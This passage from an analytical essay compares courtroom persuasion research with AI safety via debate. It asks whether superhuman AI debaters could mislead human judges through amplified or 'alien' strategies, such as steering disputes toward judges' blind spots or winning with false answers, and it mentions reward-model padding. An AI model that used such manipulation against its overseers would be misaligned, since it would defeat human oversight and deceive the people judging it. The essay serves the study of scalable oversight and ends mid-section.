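# Shared human limits in court and the gap between human judges and superhuman AI debaters

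## What the claim says about courts and about AI debate

An adversarial trial is a contest between two parties before a neutral decision-maker. Each party, usually through a lawyer (the advocate), presents evidence, questions the other side's witnesses and argues for the conclusion it wants. In the United States, a judge decides questions of law, and a fact-finder (usually a jury, sometimes the judge) decides questions of fact, such as whether the defendant fired the shot. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* compares trials with a method for training AI and notes that the final arbiter of the facts in a trial is always human. The advocates and witnesses are also human.

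That method is AI safety via debate, or "debate" for short. Two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. Unlike lawyers in court, the debaters may come to think far better than the judge. How much this gap matters depends on why trials work as well as they do.

### The 2018 proposal

Developers often train an AI system by asking people to rate its behaviour, but this stops working once the behaviour is too complicated for a person to rate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, introduced debate to address this problem. They proposed that a second AI system should help the person by attacking what the first one says.

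Two AI debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The statements are kept short partly to make it harder to manipulate the judge. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by going easy on the other. The debaters learn by self-play, competing against copies of themselves, as the strongest Go and chess programs did. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The hope is that training has shown honest answers to be the best way to survive attack.

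That hope rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test by experiment. Language models in 2018 could not yet debate in ordinary language, and the paper's only experiment had programs argue over images of handwritten digits. Work on the idea continues, notably at the UK AI Security Institute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues there, sets out the assumptions and further research that debate would need.

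### Why a weak judge might be enough

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. A judge who hears only that cannot tell whether somewhere better exists. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can follow each step. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debate covers only one of a great many lines of argument, but if both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the others, because Alice would have used a better objection if she had one.

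Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example in which debate saves the judge much of the work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when the true count is 78,498. A judge is unlikely to count them all, but can make Alice state how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts must also be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to it, and Alice has to split that half again. After about twenty rounds, the dispute has shrunk to a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Doubling the original range adds only one round.

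The general result comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory solving problems takes. It replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H that returns "true" or "false". If one system supplies an answer x to a question q and H checks it, they can settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) is true?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes "is there an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y?", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

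Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and it doesn't address whether human judges are reliable. In the theorem, H is right about the last step by construction. A human judge can be wrong there, and a debater who plays perfectly will exploit the mistake if doing so wins. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, concedes that people might be poor judges, either because they can't settle even the simplest disputed facts or because they believe what they want to believe. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who drops the bias once someone reveals it could still produce unbiased results, but a judge who welcomes support for the bias would produce worse results than before. They suspected that a threshold of ability separates the two outcomes and did not know which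 side of it people fall on.

### What the proposal says about courts

The 2018 paper calls human adversarial argument a useful analogy for AI debate. It singles out the law because experts there explain details to judges or juries who have no knowledge of the field. The aim was to learn when legal argument reaches the truth and when it fails, and to use that to design better debates.

Irving and colleagues also saw differences between court and AI debate. A defence lawyer has to argue for the defence, but an AI debater chooses its own answer, and both debaters may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either to lie. An AI debater also loses if a single flaw is exposed, even if it made five other points. This strict rule allows a large dispute to be narrowed to a single line of argument. They worried that human judges would find the rule unnatural and keep believing an emotionally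 convincing point after a related one had been refuted.

Letting debaters choose their answers gives only limited protection against deception. They no longer have to lie, but they are still rewarded for winning. If some trick makes a false answer win more often than the true one, training will favour the false answer, even if no one asked for deception. Experimenters have also tended to remove this freedom. Irving and colleagues made one player in the digit game honest and the other a liar, and Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, assigned their debaters the answers they had to defend. These experiments are closer to a trial than the original proposal is.

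### The shared-cognition claim

According to the shared-cognition claim, courts work partly because advocates, witnesses and fact-finders have the same mental limits, so persuasion can exploit only weaknesses that people already know. An advocate can discover only a limited number of tricks, because she has to find them with a human brain. The opposing advocate can probably recognise any trick she finds and describe it to the jury in a sentence or two. Because people already know about these weaknesses, courts have been able to write rules that guard against some of them. American judges, for instance, may exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

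The claim requires only that wrong verdicts come about in ways people understand, not that verdicts are usually right. The word "partly" is also needed, because advocates who mislead a court risk their licences and witnesses who lie risk prison. The threat of punishment may therefore explain some of what seems to be due to shared cognition. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, observes that AI systems remain outside the norms and institutions that constrain people.

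If the claim is true, debate between superhuman systems lacks a protection that trials have always had. In a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the human ability to tell good arguments from bad evolved in a contest with human persuaders and is roughly balanced against the pressure they could apply. On his view, a system that searches much harder for sentences people will rate highly should find ones that they rate highly even though they are false. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue similarly that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but that a superintelligent system could plausibly discover strategies quite unlike those people are prepared for.

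Ngo accepted most of Yudkowsky's reasoning but thought it counted in favour of debate, which might raise the complexity of the arguments people can reliably evaluate. Ngo granted that debate would eventually fail, but perhaps only after it had done its most important work. Yudkowsky's thought experiment also has a single system talking to a single rater, whereas debate adds an opponent with a strong incentive to object. Much of the disagreement is about whether that opponent can make the judge understand what is going on.

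### The two gaps in ability

Arguments about debate often fail to distinguish two differences in ability. The debater-judge gap is the difference between those who argue and the one who decides. Irving and colleagues imagine two AI systems disputing a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that both debaters know well and the judge has never seen. The debater-debater gap is the difference between the two sides, as when an experienced trial lawyer faces a defendant who has no lawyer.

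AI debate tries to keep the gap in ability between the two debaters near zero. If one were much stronger, it might tell lies that the other could not refute, so self-play uses the same underlying network for both sides. But the gap between debaters and judge grows with each more capable generation of AI. In court, by contrast, opposing advocates are often unequal, but even the most learned witness has the same kind of mind as the jurors.

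An expert witness mainly knows more than the jury, but a superhuman debater would also think better than the judge. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect the future gap to include reasoning ability and persuasiveness. Most experiments imitate the gap by hiding a text or an image from the judge, who can still reason as well as the debaters. Evidence from expert testimony in court is limited in the same way. It can show how people cope with someone who knows more than they do, but it shows rather little about how they would cope with someone who thinks better.

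### Three grades of persuasion

A familiar bias is a known weakness in judgment that people can recognise once someone points it out. A lawyer who asks for huge damages, expecting the jury to settle nearer to that sum, is using anchoring, the pull of the first number heard. Training does not remove this weakness, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that even professional judges show it. On the AI side, Shah and colleagues describe how reward models, programs that learn to imitate human raters, come to give longer answers higher scores whether or not they are better. A system that pads its answers to raise its score is exploiting a bias that any teacher who marks essays would recognise.

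An amplified strategy uses a familiar method in an amount or at a speed no human can match. Litigants approach this when they give the other side more documents than it can read before trial. AI systems go further. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems arguing about British policy wrote 294 words a reply, almost instantly, while elite human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI systems' method was to supply information. An unusual mixture of methods doesn't make a strategy strange either. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reports that language models rely on logic and evidence where people rely more on emotion and social pressure, but all of these appeals are old.

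An alien strategy exploits a weakness that people do not know of and would not recognise when someone used it on them. A courtroom example has to be invented: an advocate presents true exhibits in an order that makes jurors convict, and neither opposing counsel nor a psychologist with a recording of the trial can explain why. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes how AI debaters could exploit such a weakness. If judges err on one per cent of the questions they ordinarily meet, and nobody knows which, trained debaters might use their influence over which questions reach the judge to steer nearly every dispute into that one per cent. The judge's excellent record on ordinary questions would then offer no protection.

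In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect AI research agents to make "alien mistakes", errors so unlike human ones that reviewers may miss them even when they are easy to correct. They note that language models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues that a human reviewer would not think to check. This is evidence that text can carry signals people overlook, but not that those signals influence human readers.

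A first test of whether an AI's strategy is alien or amplified is to slow the AI down. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, its lead over debaters they had coached fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero, which suggests amplification. A surviving lead alone would not have shown that the strategy was alien, since the AI might just have picked better arguments. Nor would it be enough to sort the AI's techniques by a standard list. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) uses a list of 42, from expert endorsement to authority impersonation, but a transcript could be full of listed techniques and still persuade people for some other reason.

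A better test would start with debates that an AI won with a false answer while writing no more, and no faster, than a person. Experienced advocates and psychologists would study the transcripts, knowing the right answer and with no time limit. If they could identify what misled the judges, and judges warned about it then resisted, the weakness would be one that people can recognise. The strategy would look alien if the experts found no cause, human writers who copied every technique in the transcript failed to reproduce the effect, and the effect vanished when someone changed a seemingly unimportant detail. The test needs questions with known answers, which Irving and Askell also called for in debate experiments. Without them, researchers couldn't tell a transcript in which the judge fell for an alien strategy from one in which the honest side won.

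## How shared human limits restrain persuasion in a trial

If shared human limits restrain persuasion in court, they must do so through the people in the trial. An advocate can use only the tricks they can think of. The opposing advocate can expose a trick, the judge can forbid it, and the jurors can refuse to believe it. Each of these protections depends on people having similar minds, and each can fail.

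### What an advocate thinks of trying

A lawyer planning a case has to predict how jurors will react to it. One way is to imagine hearing the evidence for the first time, notice what seems moving, dull or suspicious, and keep only what is convincing. This works to the extent that jurors react as lawyers do, but it also limits which ways of persuading jurors lawyers are likely to find. If some wording would sway jurors for a reason that no lawyer could feel or guess, a lawyer would use it only by accident and probably wouldn't notice that it had worked.

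Lawyers also learn from results, though unevenly. *The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* describes 1986 research in which Linz, Penrod and McDonald compared lawyers' ratings of their own performance with jurors' ratings. Prosecutors' ratings were close to the jurors', but defence lawyers often rated themselves more highly than the jurors did. The researchers suggested that prosecutors get more frequent and accurate feedback.

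Some lawyers seek feedback before the trial. One, writing for the legal software company Eve, describes drafting the strongest version of each side's case and having 300 to 700 people decide it. Testing on that scale could reveal that an argument persuades people for reasons nobody understands, so it weakens the restraint that shared human limits place on persuasion. But people still write the versions, and a law firm can afford to test only a few. An AI debater in training writes its own arguments and can try huge numbers of them on a program that imitates the judge.

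### How an opponent exposes a trick

Suppose a prosecutor shows the jury a photograph of the victim's wounds four times. The defence lawyer notices the repetition, feels its effect and works out that it makes people angry. She tells the jurors that the photograph may anger them but doesn't show who held the knife. They can compare her explanation with what they felt. She relies on having reactions like theirs. Otherwise she might miss the trick, or describe it in terms that the jurors couldn't check against their own experience.

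Some experimental evidence suggests that this kind of exposure works. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), reviewed experiments in which people tried, often unsuccessfully, to disregard something they had heard. It helped most when something destroyed the information's credibility, or at least cast doubt on it. In one experiment, telling people to ignore incriminating information made no difference, but the information lost some or all of its influence when they had reason to suspect the motives behind its disclosure.

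An objection alone is less effective. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that telling jurors to ignore evidence did not effectively remove its influence. Jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason. If the judge overrules the objection, the evidence carries extra weight because the dispute has drawn attention to it. Wistrich and colleagues cite a trial manual's warning that asking for an instruction to disregard evidence shows the jury that the evidence matters. An opponent who recognises a trick may therefore sensibly say nothing about it.

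### Rules that guard against familiar mistakes

Rules of evidence spare lawyers from exposing the same tricks in every trial. Some serve other purposes, such as letting clients speak freely to their lawyers. Others keep out relevant evidence because people expect jurors to misuse it. Federal Rule 609, for example, generally bars lawyers from attacking a witness's credibility with a conviction more than ten years old, since jurors may turn against someone for an old mistake.

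Rule 403 is more general. Its balancing test, described earlier, applies to unfair prejudice and also to evidence that would confuse the issues or waste time. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it tempts jurors to decide on an improper basis, often an emotional one. Hurting one side's case isn't enough. The photograph of the wounds might fail this test if nobody disputed how the victim died.

Courts limit closing arguments in a similar way. American lawyers generally may not urge jurors to put themselves in the victim's place, vouch personally for a witness or rely on facts not in evidence. Courts ban the first because imagining oneself as the victim arouses sympathy so effectively.

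Rule 403 seems broad enough to cover a trick that no one has seen before. But the opposing lawyer has to notice the danger and object, and the judge has to imagine how the evidence would mislead. Both rely on the same faculties as the advocate who offered the evidence. If it seems harmless to all of them, it will reach the jury. Appeals seldom correct such mistakes. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count that appeals courts reversed only thirty trial verdicts for errors of evidence in 1990, when federal district courts were holding about 20,000 trials a year.

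### Jurors' defences against deception

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", or guarding against misinformation from others. A listener can be vigilant about the source, by asking whether the speaker is competent and honest, and about the content, by checking whether it fits what the listener already believes. Sperber and colleagues think dishonesty is a larger danger than incompetence, because even a competent speaker may gain by deceiving. A trial makes speakers' interests unusually plain, because every juror knows that each lawyer wants to win.

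Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's authors, went further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are hard to fool. Mercier argues that propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they contradict what people already believe, and that listeners who can't properly evaluate a message tend to reject it. If that is right, confusing jurors or wearing them down would make them more stubborn rather than more gullible. *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* discusses apparent exceptions, believers who make dissenters unwelcome and seem to have abandoned their usual caution, but a jury in a trial can't shut out the other side.

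Jurors rely on cues to decide when to doubt a lawyer. They can discount a statement because it serves the lawyer's interest, or reject one that clashes with common sense. Neither check helps much when every statement is true and plausible and the lawyer persuades by how he or she arranges them.

### How jurors turn evidence into a story

How evidence is arranged matters a good deal. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, had people from jury pools decide cases individually and proposed what became known as the story model. In this model, jurors first organise the evidence into a story about who did what and why, filling the gaps from their own knowledge of the world. They then learn the available verdicts from the judge's instructions and choose the one that best fits their story. Hastie and Pennington (1996) stressed that the decision rests on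 this story rather than on the raw evidence, which reaches jurors in a scrambled order.

Jurors fill gaps in the evidence from their own experience. In one of Pennington's cases, a man out drinking had stabbed someone to death. According to a column from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume that he had gone home to fetch the knife, which would make the killing premeditated. Working-class jurors found it easier to believe that he always carried one. People whose minds work the same way may still draw opposite conclusions from the same facts, so an advocate who considers only how she would react will misjudge some of the jury.

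Pennington and Hastie also gave people identical evidence in a murder case and varied only its order, presenting it either in the sequence of the events or witness by witness, as in a normal trial. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the sequence of the events, 78 per cent voted to convict, compared with 31 per cent when only the defence's did. In related work, people remembered the evidence equally well whether or not its order made it easy to build a story, so better memory doesn't explain the difference.

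This comes close to the invented example of an advocate who wins by putting true exhibits in the right order, except that here people can explain why the order matters. A case is easier to believe when it is easier to follow, and an opponent can respond by telling a clear story too. Still, a juror who finds one side more believable has little reason to suspect that the order of the evidence is responsible. Researchers had to compare groups of people to measure how much the order mattered.

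Opening statements let each side supply a story early, but research conflicts on how soon jurors take a side. Weld and Danzig reported in 1940 that jurors in a civil case made up their minds early and that later testimony mostly changed how sure they were. Pyszczynski and Wrightsman found in 1981 that a long opening by the prosecutor produced early judgments of guilt that persisted. Yet in a later survey of more than 3,500 jurors, only 6 per cent said they had begun to favour a side after the prosecution's opening.

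*The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* reviews this work and adds a survey of 572 people who had served as jurors in a federal court in Iowa. Their ratings of the prosecution's or plaintiff's opening statement did not predict the verdict, but each extra point for that side's closing argument, on a five-point scale, was associated with about five times the odds of a verdict in its favor. However, jurors gave these ratings after their service ended, so they may have rated a closing argument more highly because it came from the side they had voted for.

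The 6 per cent figure is also accurate only if jurors know when their opinions began to form. A juror can feel undecided while already interpreting each witness's testimony to fit the prosecutor's story. The surveys therefore don't refute the experiments, though the days of testimony and deliberation in a real trial probably weaken whatever effect an opening statement has.

### How often judges and juries agree

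If legal training made people much harder to fool, judges and juries should often disagree. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel tested this in *The American Jury* (1966) by asking judges how they would decide the cases their juries were hearing. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the study in Los Angeles, Maricopa County in Arizona, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges were instructed on the questionnaire to record their own verdict before the jury returned. The table counts half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

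| | Kalven and Zeisel: 3,576 trials, 1950s | Eisenberg and colleagues: 318 trials, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

The agreement totals are less impressive than they look because judges and juries both convict most defendants. Two deciders who ignored the evidence but convicted at the same rates as the judges and juries would still agree about 61 per cent of the time. In the later study, agreement also ranged from 64 per cent in Washington to 89 per cent in Maricopa County.

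Kalven and Zeisel concluded that juries generally understood the evidence, and Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that judges and juries disagreed because the evidence or law was complicated. Judges mostly seemed willing to convict on less proof than juries. Among cases where the judge rated the evidence as middling, there were 35 in which only the judge would have convicted and 10 in which only the jury did. Kalven and Zeisel also thought that close evidence "liberated" juries to act on values outside the law, an idea that Farrell and Givelber (2010) revisit in *Liberation Reconsidered*.

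So judges and jurors appear to follow a trial similarly, as the shared-cognition claim predicts. Their agreement doesn't show that either is right, because they hear the same advocates, and a trick that worked on both would raise the agreement rate. *Jury Decision Making* notes that in most cases nobody can know whether the jury reached the correct verdict. To find out what misleads a decision-maker, researchers have to change one thing and hold everything else constant.

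### Judges who know better

Researchers have run such experiments on sitting judges, often to test anchoring. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, from the 1970s, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65.

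In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges at a conference. The judges read about a man who lost the use of his legs when a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him, and decided how much compensation to award. Some first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that type of federal lawsuit. The man's injuries were so serious that the motion clearly had no merit, but the judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from those who never saw it.

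Bennett (2014), in *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing*, describes German experiments with even less relevant numbers. In one, judges and prosecutors imagined a reporter calling to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a certain figure. Their sentences averaged about 25 months when the figure was one year and 33 months when it was three years. In others, they set the prosecutor's demand themselves by rolling loaded dice, and the result still influenced their sentences. Experienced judges were just as susceptible as beginners and felt more certain of their decisions.

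Wistrich and colleagues then tested whether judges could set aside information that the law required them to ignore. They gave 265 judges at five conferences a questionnaire with several short cases, some of them on other subjects. One group of judges read the basic facts of a case. Another group read the same facts plus information they were not supposed to use, and in several cases they first ruled on whether to exclude it. For those cases, the last column includes only the judges who excluded it.

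| Extra information | Decision | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff would settle for $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff would settle for $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his own lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
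| Plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Drug offender's disclosures under a promise not to use them | Gave minimum sentence | 12 of 12 | 6 of 13 |
| Police search found drugs and a gun | Found grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |

The effect of the old fraud conviction was only marginally significant, and the result of the search made no detectable difference. Judges also managed to ignore a confession that police obtained after the defendant asked for a lawyer. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the study, gives conviction rates of 17.7 per cent without the confession and 20.7 per cent with it. In the other cases, judges who excluded the information were still partly influenced by it. Counting only those judges probably understates the effect, since judges who admitted the information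 presumably gave it more weight.

Judges may sometimes have used the information on purpose. For example, the plaintiff admitted that he had never asked for the film credit he was suing over, and a judge who wants the right result has a reason to take that into account. *Intentionally Biased* (Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) argues that people often choose to use information they think is relevant, even when they are supposed to ignore it. This could explain several rows of the table, but not the effect of the loaded dice, because nobody thinks a dice roll is relevant to the length of a prison sentence.

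All of these were short written cases with nothing at stake. Wistrich and colleagues accept that the fuller information in a real trial might weaken an anchor, but they doubt it would remove the effect, because a specific sum of money stands out. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) review a wider body of research, including field studies as well as experiments, and find that several factors outside the law influence judges.

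### Why knowing about a bias does not remove it

The judges in the settlement cases had a written reminder that the demand was inadmissible, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the results. One explanation of anchoring is contrast. Writing in Reason, the researchers compare it to the way an adult looks small beside an elephant and large beside a cat. An award of $2 million seems restrained next to $10 million. The judge believes they are assessing the injury and doesn't notice the number's influence. A judge who tried to correct for it wouldn't know how much to add or subtract.

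People also tend to notice bias in others and miss it in themselves, which psychologists call the "bias blind spot". Bennett, a federal trial judge, says that because of this, judges who have heard of anchoring still believe their own sentences are free of it, while those who haven't can't guard against it. Trying harder to ignore information may not help either, since Wistrich and colleagues cite some studies in which the effort to suppress it made it more influential.

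The shared-cognition claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Shared limits help others recognise many tricks, such as a rival with a reason to look or a researcher with a control group, but they don't help the person being tricked. Sometimes even an observer can't detect a trick by introspection. Nobody could tell from a single award of $882,000 that a frivolous motion had lowered it. Lawyers had long known that asking for more money could bring in more, but only experiments showed that random numbers can influence awards too.

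Once someone has identified a bias, a court can protect a judge who can't resist it. Bennett proposes that judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the range that the federal sentencing guidelines recommend. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that a judge who has heard the parties' settlement demands should let another judge try the case. Both remedies control what the judge sees and when, which is possible only if someone already knows which information biases the judge.

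## Expert witnesses who know far more than the jury

The judges in the anchoring experiments could understand the cases they were deciding, but when an expert testifies, the people deciding the case often don't know the subject and can't check what they hear. This is the closest courts come to the gap between superhuman AI debaters and human judges, though the expert's advantage is only in knowledge.

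### What an expert may do

Most witnesses in an American trial may testify only about what they saw, heard or otherwise perceived, though they may give opinions based on those perceptions, such as that a driver seemed drunk. Someone who qualifies as an expert through training or experience may give opinions about events they never witnessed, and may rely on data that other people collected. For example, a pathologist who did not witness the crime can tell the jury when the victim died.

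From the 1920s, many judges admitted scientific evidence if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal trial judges gatekeepers, who must decide for themselves whether the science behind an expert's testimony is reliable and relevant before the jury hears it. General acceptance still counts, but the Court suggested that judges also ask whether the theory is falsifiable, how often the method gives wrong answers and whether other scientists have reviewed the work. Many state courts now apply the same or a similar test.

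The Court expected some bad science to get past the judge. It thought that cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof would protect jurors from it.

### How well judges and lawyers spot bad science

In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the *Daubert* criteria. Only about one judge in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, the requirement that some possible observation could prove a theory wrong, and about as few understood error rates. Judges did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which they can apply by relying on what scientists think of the work, without being able to evaluate the science themselves.

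Explaining a technical term over the telephone is harder than noticing a flaw in a study, so the survey may make judges look worse than they are. But judges also did badly in experiments that gave them a study to evaluate. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews these experiments, many of them her own, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one, judges read about a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist planned to testify about her own research. Some read about a sound study, and others read about one with a serious defect, such as having no control group. The judges were no more likely to admit the sound study than the flawed ones.

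Lawyers who read the same materials also failed to distinguish the sound study from the flawed ones. Ninety-five per cent said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whatever the quality of the study. They rarely planned to cross-examine the psychologist about whether the study's design supported its conclusions, and they were as likely to do so when the study was sound as when it was flawed. This is a problem for *Daubert*, because lawyers can't explain a flaw to the jury if they haven't noticed it.

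### The hair comparison review

Microscopic hair comparison shows what can happen when none of these protections works. An examiner compares a hair from the crime scene with a sample of the suspect's hairs, often about 50, on more than twenty features such as colour and internal structure. If the features agree, the examiner reports that the hairs are "consistent".

How much a hair match means depends on how many other people have similar hair. In a city of a million people, features shared by one person in ten would leave 100,000 possible sources, while features shared by one in a million would leave about one. Examiners didn't know how common the features were, because nobody had reliably measured it.

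Many FBI hair examiners testified as if they knew more than they did. After DNA tests helped to clear three men whom FBI examiners had testified against, the FBI agreed to review its old cases with the Justice Department and two organisations that represent defendants' interests. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) announced the first results. Examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials in which their testimony helped the prosecution, or 96 per cent. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or in laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death. The reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases, and nine of those 33 defendants had already been executed.

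*Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2018 the reviewers had found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts. They counted testimony as an error if it went further than the science allowed. Some examiners said or implied that a hair could have come only from the defendant. Others gave a probability that no data supported, or cited the thousands of hairs they had examined as if that showed how accurate they were. In a 1990 trial in California, an examiner from outside the FBI multiplied odds of 1 in 2,700 for one hair by 1 in 48 for another and told the jury that the chance of a coincidence was 1 in 129,600. He disowned the calculation almost twenty years later.

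The 96 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the hairs came from someone else. In a set of FBI cases from 1996 to 2000, examiners linked 80 hairs to a particular person, and DNA tests ruled that person out for nine of them. Even these results don't show how often an innocent person's hair would seem to match, since many of the 80 may really have come from the suspects. Hair comparison gave jurors some information, but they had no way of knowing how much.

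### Why cross-examination did not stop it

People had long criticised the method. As the Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* recounts, an appeals court warned in 1882 that such evidence was "of a most dangerous character". By 1976, Barry Gaudette, a leading researcher in the field, was saying that examiners should not claim a hair came from a particular person. At an FBI-hosted conference in 1985, the forensic scientist Peter DeForest objected to examiners who told juries they had never seen two people's hairs look alike. A federal judge in Oklahoma ruled hair testimony inadmissible in 1995, but an appeals court held that the judge had used the wrong legal standard, and other courts kept admitting such testimony.

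Defence lawyers often found the weak point in an expert's testimony. At Michael Blair's murder trial in Texas in 1994, the examiner said there were strong signs that a hair from a park had come from Blair. Under cross-examination, he agreed that nobody could say a hair came from a particular person. The prosecutor then got him to agree that two hairs belonged either to Blair or to someone with exactly the same characteristics. Jurors may well have assumed that such a person would be very rare. The defence lawyer couldn't tell them how rare, because no such figure existed. Blair was convicted and later exonerated.

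In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld studied the trials of people whom DNA evidence later cleared. Prosecution analysts testified in 137 of these cases, using hair comparison and other methods, and gave invalid testimony in 60 per cent of them. Defence lawyers rarely cross-examined the analysts about invalid science, and when they did, judges seldom provided relief. The University of Virginia reported that only 19 of these defendants had their own experts, because courts routinely refuse to pay for them.

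The adversarial contest may have made the testimony worse. FBI examiners made erroneous statements in 93 per cent of the transcripts but in only half of the 1,729 laboratory reports the reviewers also checked. Cole and colleagues think the most plausible reason is a desire to win the trial. They say the difference could also arise because testimony is longer than a report, and so has more room for mistakes, or because many of the reports may have come from cases that never went to trial.

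Accurate testimony could mislead jurors too. At Steven Avery's rape trial in 1985, an analyst testified that a hair on his shirt was "consistent" with the victim's, but conceded that she could say only that it was "not impossible" that the hair was hers. Taken literally, that testimony is almost worthless as evidence. The jury convicted Avery, and DNA tests later showed that he was not the rapist. In the exoneration cases that Cole and colleagues examined, state and local examiners had kept within the FBI's limits 61 per cent of the time.

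Exonerations can't show how often cautious wording led to an acquittal, because they include only people who were convicted. But in an experiment by Dawn McQuiston-Surrett and Michael Saks, the cautious phrase "similar in all microscopic characteristics" damaged the defence as much as the word "match". This suggests that forbidding exaggeration would not have been enough. Jurors seem to have paid more attention to the fact that a scientist had linked the defendant to the crime than to how weak the link was.

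### Does an opposing expert help?

An obvious remedy is to give the defence its own expert. Whether this works depends on whether it makes jurors more discerning or only more suspicious. Suppose jurors believe sound and unsound experts equally often, 70 per cent of the time. If an opposing expert makes them believe sound experts 80 per cent of the time and unsound ones 30 per cent, they have become more discerning. If belief in both falls to 40 per cent, they have only become more suspicious, and will reject more good science as well as more bad science.

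Levett and Kovera tested this in an experiment published in 2008. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence, and the researchers varied how good the expert's methods were. The prosecution either called no expert, called one who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or called one who also addressed the defence expert's methods.

Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert. It made no difference whether the defence expert's research was sound, or whether the prosecution's expert discussed the methods behind it. The opposing testimony made jurors more suspicious but no better at telling good science from bad, so a defendant with good science lost as much from it as one with bad science.

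Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, reports three further studies using other materials, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. A conventional opposing expert again made jurors doubt all the experts. Levett also tried several improvements and concluded that they needed more testing. Later work with Kovera suggested that jurors doubted all the experts because hearing them disagree led jurors to question whether scientists accepted the research at all.

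The Association for Psychological Science article describes two methods that did help jurors recognise flaws, though not every kind.

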